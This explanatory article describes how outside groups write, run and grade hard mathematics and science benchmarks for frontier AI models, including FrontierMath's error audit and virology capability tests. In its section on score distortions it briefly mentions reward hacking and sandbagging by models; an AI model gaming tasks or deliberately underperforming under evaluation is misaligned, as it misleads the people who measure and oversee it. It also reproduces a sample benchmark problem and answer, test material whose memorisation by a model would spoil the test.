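# How outside organisations build and grade hard mathematics and science tests for frontier AI models

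## What an outside-built evaluation is

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models measure them with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. In mathematics and the natural sciences, much of the hardest material comes from outside the companies, from university mathematicians and scientists, research institutes, and specialist testing organisations. These outsiders may write the questions, run the model or grade its answers, and some do all three. They work mainly on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

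In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% (97.6% in its results table) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set holds 43 problems, two of which are public and do not count towards the usual score, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI, not Epoch, ran the test, and it reported the best result over all the settings that control how long the model reasons. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to a part of it that no other AI company can see. Three months before the launch, Epoch had released a new version of the whole benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of its problems. All of this affects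 how much can be concluded from the score, though none of it makes the score wrong.

### Who does what

Six roles recur in these tests. The developer trains the model. A funder pays for the test. The benchmark builder decides what the test should measure, recruits the people who write it and sets the scoring rule. Question writers compose the problems and the reference answers, which count as correct in scoring. The evaluator runs the model on the questions, and the grader decides whether each response earns credit. The grader can be a computer program, as on FrontierMath, where the model submits a few lines of Python code that return a number or other mathematical object and receives one point or none. A panel of experts usually grades written proofs.

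One organisation can hold several of these roles. For the 98% figure, OpenAI was the developer, funder and evaluator, Epoch was the builder, and the mathematicians were the writers. When Epoch runs models on FrontierMath and publishes the scores, it is both builder and evaluator. Readers therefore learn little from the word "independent" unless they know which role it describes. Outsiders wrote the questions that Astra answered, but OpenAI itself ran the test behind its 98% figure.

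### Four arrangements

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark and owns them, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. OpenAI can read the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch keeps to itself. OpenAI's competitors don't have this access. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, and it argues that building a problem set of this quality and size takes substantial resources.

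A builder can also design a benchmark independently and test the models itself. ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests of abstract reasoning, did so with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The games are not mathematics, but they show what a builder can learn by running the models. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games to establish how many actions a person needs. It then ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries and checks while it works on a task. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness used OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a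 best score of 99.9% with it. OpenAI published the 99.9% in its announcement and said in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real-world use better. ARC Prize published both figures. It treats the lower one as a measure of how models compare under one plain interface, and the higher one as a measure of how well a model does with the equipment its developer designed for it.

Some tests resemble a competition that developers are invited to enter. In October 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave ten research problems to five AI systems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty expert reviewers then graded the anonymised solutions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided a harness for one of the five entries, and the organisers tested Astra directly. Astra on its own solved seven problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls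 Astra many times and checks the work, solved nine, at a cost of $1,888 compared with $36 for Astra alone, according to First Proof (2026). The organisers control the questions, the time limit and the grading, so a developer decides little beyond whether to take part and what to enter. The project still has financial ties to developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it unrestricted donations.

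In the remaining arrangement, a developer lets outsiders test a model before its public release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that testers receive early versions of the model and sign non-disclosure agreements, and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Most of the tests concern dangers, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or models that deceive their overseers. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, includes sections on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour. The arrangements can overlap. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch ran FrontierMath, a commissioned mathematics benchmark, on an earlier model, GPT-5.4, before its release, and that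 the "Pro" version scored 50% on the three easier tiers and 38% on Tier 4.

### Why developers went outside

The plainest reason for outsiders to build these tests is expertise. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would take considerably longer, according to the abstract reproduced in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026). To write and check such questions in-house, a company would need a specialist in each small area of each science. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, lists extra expertise and staff as one of three purposes of outside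 assessment. The other two are confirming a developer's own tests and approaching the same claim by a different method. The document concerns safety testing and gives the developers' view, but the shortage it describes applies at least as strongly to research mathematics.

Older tests had also stopped being useful because of saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. By late 2024 this was happening to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 recounts in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). FrontierMath was created in response, and when it launched in November 2024 the leading models solved under 2% of it. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best score on that tier was about 5%. Fourteen months later it was saturated too. The same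 has happened in the sciences, where the six models in OpenAI's table for Astra all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These numbers reflect a real change in what the models can do. By late 2026 they were settling questions that mathematicians had left open. In May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists both results. Astra then helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It also scored 98% on TheoPhysEval,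 at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Success is much rarer when someone else chooses the open problems and caps the spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a trial on 68 significant unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 to spend on each. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

A developer's reports of its own successes are less credible because the developer chose what to report. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing the number of failed attempts, or tell what the model contributed without knowing the costs and the amount of human guidance. Epoch also observes that the most impressive results came from inside the companies, which disclosed little about how they obtained them. One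 reason OpenAI gives for inviting outsiders is that they protect it against "self-confirmation" and blind spots, which benefits the developer regardless of what the public believes. This benefit depends on the outsider controlling something that matters to the result, so a developer does not get it just by borrowing an outsider's questions.

### What can distort a score

A score measures a model working in a particular harness with a particular budget. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and when it is weak, the score is low and reveals little about the model. In a test of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy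 third party evaluations* (2026), which cites this case, recommends that testers describe such a result as a lower bound. Epoch cuts a model off at one million tokens per FrontierMath problem. OpenAI's practice of reporting the best score at any effort setting tends to overstate performance instead, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to lie above the model's true level.

The playbook also names five threats to a score's validity. Reward hacking means getting credit through a flaw in the task or the scorer instead of doing the task. Refusals distort a result when a model declines questions it might have answered. Contamination raises a score because the model saw the questions, the answers or close variants in training, or found them during the test, for example on the web. Broken problems are invalid tasks, such as ones with a wrong reference answer, ambiguous wording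 or a missing file. Sandbagging is when a model that shows awareness of being evaluated deliberately underperforms.

These threats are more serious because they distort scores in different directions. Reward hacking and contamination make a model look stronger than it is, while refusals and sandbagging make it look weaker. Broken problems mostly make scores too low, though some contain a shortcut that makes them too high. The effects can be large. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after its reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI omitted two Claude models from its results on three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions.

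Even a test free of all five faults carries a statistical error, because it contains only so many questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The formula treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones and estimates how much the score would typically change with a different draw. The usual 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. OpenAI's table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.2% on Tier 4, which is 30 out of 41. The standard error is √(0.732 × 0.268 / 41), or about 0.069, so the margin is about 14 percentage points and the result is compatible with a true success rate from roughly 60% to 87%. On the 295 problems of the easier tiers, the same score would have a margin of about 5 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions, which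 is difficult when each one takes a specialist's time. The calculation also leaves out the five threats. A wrong reference answer or a leaked solution shifts the score but barely changes the margin.

The simple formula fails near 100% because it allows scores above the maximum. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, puts Astra's 40 out of 41 between about 87% and just under 100%. The next-best Claude result in the table is 87.8%, or 36 out of 41, so the gap between the two developers is four problems. In the most favourable case for Astra, it solved every problem the Claude model solved, plus those four. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of the four, and the same model would solve all four one time in eight.

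## How FrontierMath's problems were written, checked and corrected

Epoch AI recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write FrontierMath, including professors, people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Fields Medal winners. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the announcement of the benchmark, sets out the requirements for the problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as an integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Someone who had not done the mathematics had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

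### Writing a problem

One sample problem that Epoch released with the announcement shows how an author can meet these demands. The solver must find an odd polynomial *p* of degree 19 with real coefficients, in which the leading term is *x*¹⁹ and the coefficient of *x* is −19. The curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) must split into at least three pieces (irreducible components, in algebraic geometry), not all of them straight lines. The solver then reports the value *p*(19).

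Every such curve contains the line *x* = *y*. For almost every polynomial, the rest of the curve is a single piece, so the curve has only two pieces, which is too few. A theorem about polynomials of prime degree, based on permutation group theory, leaves only two exceptions, apart from shifted and rescaled copies. One is the pure power *x*¹⁹, whose curve consists of nineteen lines. The other is the Chebyshev polynomial, which in a convenient scaling satisfies *p*(*t* + 1/*t*) = *t*¹⁹ + 1/*t*¹⁹ and whose curve consists of the line *x* = *y* and nine ellipses. The conditions on the coefficients then leave exactly one polynomial.

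The last step is arithmetic. The sequence starts with 2 and 19, and each new number is 19 times the latest one minus the one before it. This gives 359, then 6,802, and after eighteen such steps 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, which is *p*(19). Nobody will guess a 25-digit number by luck, and a program can compare it with the reference answer instantly. But the program checks only the number, so a solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials behave oddly in this respect can compute it without proving, or even knowing, that nothing else qualifies.

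According to *FrontierMath*, an encyclopedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru that summarises Epoch's technical report, authors submitted each problem with its answer, a full solution, a checking program where the answer needed one, and notes on possible ambiguities and other ways to solve it. They also rated the background knowledge required (from 1 for high school to 5 for active research), the time an expert would need to find the central idea, and the time needed to carry it out. Another mathematician then reviewed the problem blind, looking for mistakes, unclear wording, and answers that were not unique or could be guessed, and the author revised it.

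The requirement for a checkable answer affected which areas of mathematics were included. Number theory and combinatorics, where hard questions often have whole-number answers, made up about 34% of the subject tags in the version that the technical report analysed. The requirement also affects which skills the test measures. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with short final answers call for rather different abilities from contests that require proofs, for people as well as for models.

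### The tiers and the test

Epoch sorts the problems by difficulty. Tier 1 is advanced undergraduate or hard competition mathematics, Tier 2 is graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles a small exploratory project for an advanced doctoral student. The completed set of February 2025 had 300 problems, with 20% in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems in Tier 4. According to 量子位, each author spent a few weeks on a short research project in their own field and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

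The tiers reflect the judgment of experts, and Epoch AI has also tested people on the problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which about forty strong students and subject experts formed eight teams. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems from the first three tiers, with internet access but no AI. The average team solved 19%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, at a medium reasoning setting, solved about 22%. No team had experts in all four of the advanced fields covered, and Epoch picked problems that suited the participants, so neither 19% nor 35% is a human score for the whole benchmark. The organisers also marked the teams against the original reference answers, so if some of those were wrong, the human scores are too low as well.

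A model taking the test receives the problem, the type of answer expected and a tool for running Python code with eight mathematical and scientific packages. Each call to the tool can run for 30 seconds and keeps nothing from earlier calls. To answer, the model submits a Python function named answer() that takes no input and returns the result within 30 seconds. For the polynomial problem, the function could return the 25-digit number directly or compute it with a short loop.

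The one-million-token limit counts everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. At 660,000 tokens the harness makes the model submit an answer in its next message, and a model that passes one million without answering gets no credit. The limit was 100,000 tokens until November 2025, when Epoch AI raised it for all models because they were running out of tokens more and more often. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 under the old limit, which it exceeded on 3% of the problems, and 29% under a limit ten times as large.

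Other features of the harness also affect the score. The standard setup has no web search, although Epoch regards searching as legitimate because the problems are not public and mathematicians look things up. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search, solved 14 problems in Tiers 1–3 that no other model had solved by October 2025. Technical failures also lower scores. Epoch AI's page for the original version of Tier 4, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, records that Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 of the 48 private problems because requests to the model kept failing after at least ten retries. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website when GPT-5.2 Pro had similar trouble.

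### From 5% to 42%

Epoch first estimated the error rate by reviewing a random sample of problems a second time. About 1 in 20 needed correction, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues called comparable to those of other major benchmarks, such as the photograph collection ImageNet. According to systems-analysis.ru's account of the November 2024 technical report, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong reference answers, six missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess.

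Two wrong answers in 35 is just under 6%, close to the published 5%, but that figure depended on a narrow definition of error. A missing assumption can spoil a problem as much as a wrong answer can. If all three kinds of fault count, and no problem had two of them, the sample contained 10 faulty problems, or 29%. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 35 runs from about 16% to 45%, so the sample was compatible with the rate that Epoch found a year and a half later.

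Epoch AI's estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose slowly at first. In October 2025 it said its original estimate had been 7%, which covered fatal ambiguities, wrong answers and faulty checking programs. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its own models, and Epoch began an audit. According to 量子位, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first searched for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked them one by one. In a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes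 affected 147 of the 350 problems (42%), or 43% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical".

### What the reviewers missed

Epoch's changelog gives these totals without sorting the errors by type. The sample of 35 and a few documented cases give some idea of what the reviewers missed.

Missing assumptions were the most common fault in the sample, and the polynomial problem shows how easily one can arise. Suppose the author had left out the words "real coefficients". The Chebyshev family has an adjustable constant *a*, and the condition on the coefficient of *x* amounts to *a*⁹ = 1. The only real solution is *a* = 1, but there are nine complex solutions, and each gives a different value of *p*(19). An author thinking of real polynomials would probably not notice the gap. A reviewer following the author's solution could easily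 miss it too, because every line would be correct.

One of the public sample problems, labelled PLD1, had a similar error. In January 2026 Epoch corrected the wording and found that several models had correctly answered the problem as originally worded. The reference answer was for the question the author had meant to ask, and the people who checked the problem had missed the difference.

A grading program may accept the author's own answer but reject the same mathematical object written in another form, and nobody finds out until somebody submits that form. In the same month, Epoch discovered a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem. When it regraded the old responses, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. A second Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement. Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%, and only two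 configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it.

Reviewers also cannot rule out a shortcut that neither they nor the author knows about. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. The answer key was correct, but the problem was easier than its tier suggested.

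The time a thorough check takes probably explains most of the misses. The surest way to test a reference answer is to have a second specialist solve the problem without seeing the first solution. That can take days on Tier 3 and weeks on Tier 4, about as long as writing the problem. Neither Besiroglu and colleagues nor systems-analysis.ru mentions requiring this. Checking a supplied solution is much quicker, but the reviewer then starts from the author's reading of the question. A second reviewer who works the same way will tend to overlook the same things, so a second review of this kind underestimates the error rate however large the sample is.

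### How a faulty key changes a score

A model earns a point when it solves a problem and the answer key is right. Let *p* be the share of problems that the model truly solves, and *e* the share with a faulty key. (A faulty statement or grading program has the same effect.) If the faults fall equally on problems the model can and cannot solve, and a correct solution never matches a faulty key, the expected score is

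score = (1 − *e*) × *p*.

A model's score is roughly the share of problems with sound answer keys multiplied by the share of those problems it solves. On the old Tier 4, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal, so a perfect model would have scored about 62%.

The factor 1 − *e* is the same for every model, so faulty keys lower all the scores without changing their order. This fits Epoch's account that scores rose across the board on version 2 and the rankings were similar. Faulty keys also shrink the gaps between models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the two models at 88% and about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. With the old keys, the same difference in ability would have produced a gap of about 8 points, which is hard to tell from chance on 48 problems.

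GPT-5.5's scores fit the formula less well. They reportedly rose from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 73% on the new one, close to The Decoder's figure. If 73% is its true success rate, the formula gives 0.62 × 0.73, or about 45%, for the old test, ten points above the reported score. The margin of error on 48 problems is about 14 points, so chance could explain the gap. The faults may also have mostly affected problems that GPT-5.5 could solve, which would push its old score below the formula's estimate.

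The corrections cannot explain all of GPT-5.5's improvement. The model solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version (35%) and 30 of the 41 in the new one (73%). That is a gain of 13 correct answers, but Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if the model failed all 12 before the correction and solved all 12 afterwards, one more correct answer must have come from a problem that Epoch did not correct. If it solved the corrected problems at its overall rate of 73%, it gained about nine correct answers there and about four elsewhere.

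Models do vary this much between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one in Epoch's harness. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight different ones. The settings may have differed as well. The Decoder notes that the version 2 results used maximum reasoning effort, and an earlier score obtained with less effort or another harness would not be comparable.

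The formula is more accurate for a system that Google built to help mathematicians with research. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade blog, gives the system's claimed score on the old Tier 4 as 48%. Epoch reportedly scored it at 76% on the new version, from which the formula estimates an old score of 47%. With only two cases, neither well documented, the safest conclusion is that the corrections explain most of the rise in Tier 4 scores and that differences between runs explain some of the rest.

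### From under 2% to saturation

The scores below were the best or near-best at the time. Epoch ran most of the tests, but OpenAI reported the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table leaves out the 25.2% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, which came from a different harness and an unfinished version of the benchmark.

| Period | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Source |
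|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | 1 (early) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Best at the launch of Tier 4 | – | about 5% | 1 | 量子位 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | 1 | Epoch AI |
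| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 83% | 2 | systems-analysis.ru |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | 2 | OpenAI |

The large gain from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5 reflects both a stronger model and better answer keys, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The faulty keys also affect how to read the earlier rows. In October 2025 Epoch estimated how many of the Tiers 1–3 problems the models of the day could solve. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. One run solved 29% of them, all 32 together solved 46%, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Including all the other runs Epoch had on file, from any model, raised the share solved at least once to 57%, or 165 out of 290. Epoch estimated that this share would level off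 below 70% with further attempts. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models.

Epoch's later audit found faults in 43% of Tiers 1–3. If every fault had made the answer key impossible to match, models could together have solved at most 57% of the problems, which is exactly the share they had solved. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because models could surely still match the old answers to some of the faulty problems. But answers that models could not match probably explain a good part of what had looked like the limit of their ability. Epoch had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, without a single success. Extra attempts would not have helped on any of those problems whose reference answer was wrong.

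When Tier 4 opened, models had solved a combined three of its problems across all runs, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026 Astra solved the last unsolved problem and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 量子位 reported, meaning that at least one model had solved each problem at least once. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that earlier AIs would look for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

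OpenAI's figure for Astra also has support from outside the company. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, traces a score of 97.6% to Epoch's own data, from a run that Epoch started on 30 August 2026 with Astra at a medium reasoning setting. This matches the score in OpenAI's results table, though it too is the best among the several settings that Epoch tried.

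### Does the error rate discredit the test?

For about a year and a half, people outside Epoch treated FrontierMath scores as a measure of how far AI was from research mathematics, although two in five of the test's problems had a fault. The newsletter abvx mocks the belief that mathematics, at least, is a clean and objective subject for testing. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) concludes, more cautiously, that the correction reveals more about how people build benchmarks than about which model is best. Neither the authors' reputation nor two rounds of expert review prevented the errors. Epoch's published estimates of the error rate were also too low by a factor of four or more. This is arguably the more serious failure, because readers could not allow for an error rate they had no reason to suspect.

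Nobody could have done the audit much earlier, because it needed models that could solve problems correctly where the answer key was wrong. Using such models is the most efficient way to find mistakes in FrontierMath, but it was not yet possible in 2024. Under the formula's assumptions, a model gets no credit for a problem either because it failed or because it was right and the key was faulty. The share of lost points that come from correct solutions is *ep* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*p*), where *e* is the share of problems with faulty keys and *p* is the share the model truly solves. If *e* is 0.38 and a model truly solves 2% of the problems, that share is below 1%, so more than 99 of every 100 checks on its lost points would find that the model had failed. For a model that solves 80%, the share is about 60%, and most of the checks would find an error in the key.

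This is a better excuse for the late discovery than for the low estimates. The sample of 35 had already revealed six missing assumptions in 2024. Epoch could have paid specialists to solve a few dozen problems from scratch, which would have been expensive but given a far better estimate of the error rate. It could also have published the broader count alongside the narrow one.

An audit that relies on models also tends to find errors that lowered the models' scores, because it looks for problems where a model's answer differs from the key. If an author and a model make the same mistake, or a guess happens to match the key, there is no discrepancy to flag. Corrections will therefore mostly raise scores, as they did in June 2026. The mathematicians who reviewed the problems and the use of models from two rival companies provide some protection. There is no sign that the audit favoured either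 company, since the rankings stayed much the same.

The answer keys in version 2 are probably much better than the old ones. Models have now matched every reference answer in Tier 4, and an accidental match is very unlikely when the answer is, for example, a 25-digit integer. This evidence is strongest for the 31 problems that Epoch left unchanged, where author and model reached the same result independently, and weaker for the 12 corrected problems if a model's answer helped determine the correction. The old scores are a poor measure of how much mathematics a model could do in 2025, but they are reasonably reliable for ranking models against each other.

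Epoch has since begun to examine other organisations' tests. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks and give the public a consistent source of information on their quality.

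## Science tests written by outside specialists

A mathematician can check a FrontierMath reference answer by working through the problem again, but a biologist checking the answer to a question about a failed experiment may have to repeat the experiment, and the result may still be ambiguous. Builders of science tests therefore usually take their answers from specialists or published papers, although specialists disagree and papers contradict one another.

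Even a short question can have a disputable answer. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that OpenAI built with outside scientists. One sample question describes cells treated with a drug that interferes with the reading of DNA. The cells produce a shortened version of one gene's RNA, and a second compound mostly restores the full length. The reference answer for what mainly drives the change is the speed at which RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, moves along the gene. But the second compound also loosens the packaging of DNA, so a biologist could reasonably name the packaging and get no credit. The benchmark's short-answer questions lean towards physics and chemistry because questions with a number or formula as the answer are easier to write in those fields.

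Much laboratory knowledge is also unwritten. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, wanted to know how well AI models could assist virologists. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that practical work often depends on interpreting an unclear result, frequently by eye, and deciding what to do next. Scientists learn this skill from colleagues, in laboratory meetings and hallway conversations, and an exam on textbook facts does not test it.

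### Questions chosen because models fail them

GPQA, which appeared in November 2023, is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by people with doctorates. They meant the questions to be "Google-proof", so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. Two years later, they report, GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for models, set out to build a harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors submitted questions from many academic fields. Each question first went to several leading models, and human reviewers saw it only if the models failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, and 2,500 are in the final set.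 The exam has no overall human baseline, and a meaningful one would need a different specialist for almost every topic.

The models of early 2025 all scored below 15%, partly because some of them had been used to filter the questions and had already failed them. Those models are now almost two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Selecting questions that models fail has a more serious side effect because, as on FrontierMath, a wrong reference answer makes a correct solution look like a failure. Suppose that a share *e* of the submitted questions have wrong reference answers, that models solve a share *s* of the sound questions, and that models never match a wrong answer. The filter removes the sound questions that models solve and keeps all the faulty ones. The faulty share among the survivors is then

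*e* / ( *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) ).

Keeping only the questions that models fail can sharply raise the share with wrong answers. If 5% of the exam's 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and all of these got past the models, they would account for 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that did, or 27%. This is only a rough illustration, since some submissions were probably revisions of earlier ones. The share rises as models improve. Starting from the same 5%, faulty questions make up 21% of those kept when models solve 80% of the sound questions, and 51% when they solve 95%.

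The human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions. Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In five minutes, a reviewer can judge whether the answer to a question at the edge of a specialty looks plausible, but can rarely establish that it is right. FrontierMath's reviewers had more demanding instructions and still missed many errors.

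FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature, using AI analysis and human review. It estimated that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

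Phan and colleagues, who built the exam, responded with lower figures based on a different measure. They estimate that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of the public questions. In a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%. They add that the estimate would have been as high as 25% with only one reviewer per question, which suggests that further reviewers overturn many of the first reviewer's objections.

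The number of reviewers may explain part of the gap between 29% and 18%, and the definitions may explain more. FutureHouse counted misleading answers and relied on published papers, some of which are wrong. A panel of experts can also agree on an answer that newer papers have superseded. Both sides had a stake in the result, since FutureHouse builds competing biology tests and the exam's builders were defending their own work. Even at 18%, nearly one in five of these questions is in dispute, and many of the disputes can't be settled by redoing a calculation.

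### Testing laboratory know-how

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can help when a virology experiment goes wrong. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, many of them at a scientific conference. Together, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test excludes material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

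For a human baseline, virologists answered questions in the areas they considered their strongest, and averaged 22.1%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each one's strengths. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test.

A score of 22.1% seems low for specialists working in their own fields. The scoring explains part of it, because a question earns credit only if the test-taker picks out all the correct statements in a list. If a question has five statements, each judged independently, someone who is right about each statement 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who is right about each 88% of the time gets it right 53% of the time. The real questions do not follow this simple model,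 but it shows how a moderate advantage on single statements can more than double the final score.

Disagreement among experts probably explains much of the rest. Each reference answer records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying this consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training text contains the views of so many specialists. A high score is thus good evidence that a model gives the advice a group of virologists would give, but weaker evidence that the advice is right. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the reference answer. Such disagreements led to corrections on FrontierMath, but resolving them here might require an experiment.

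SecureBio also gave the same version of GPT-5.5 three text-only tests. The model beat all the experts on these too, except one who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio. The last column of the table counts only the questions a model did not refuse.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | None |
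| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential methods of molecular biology | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
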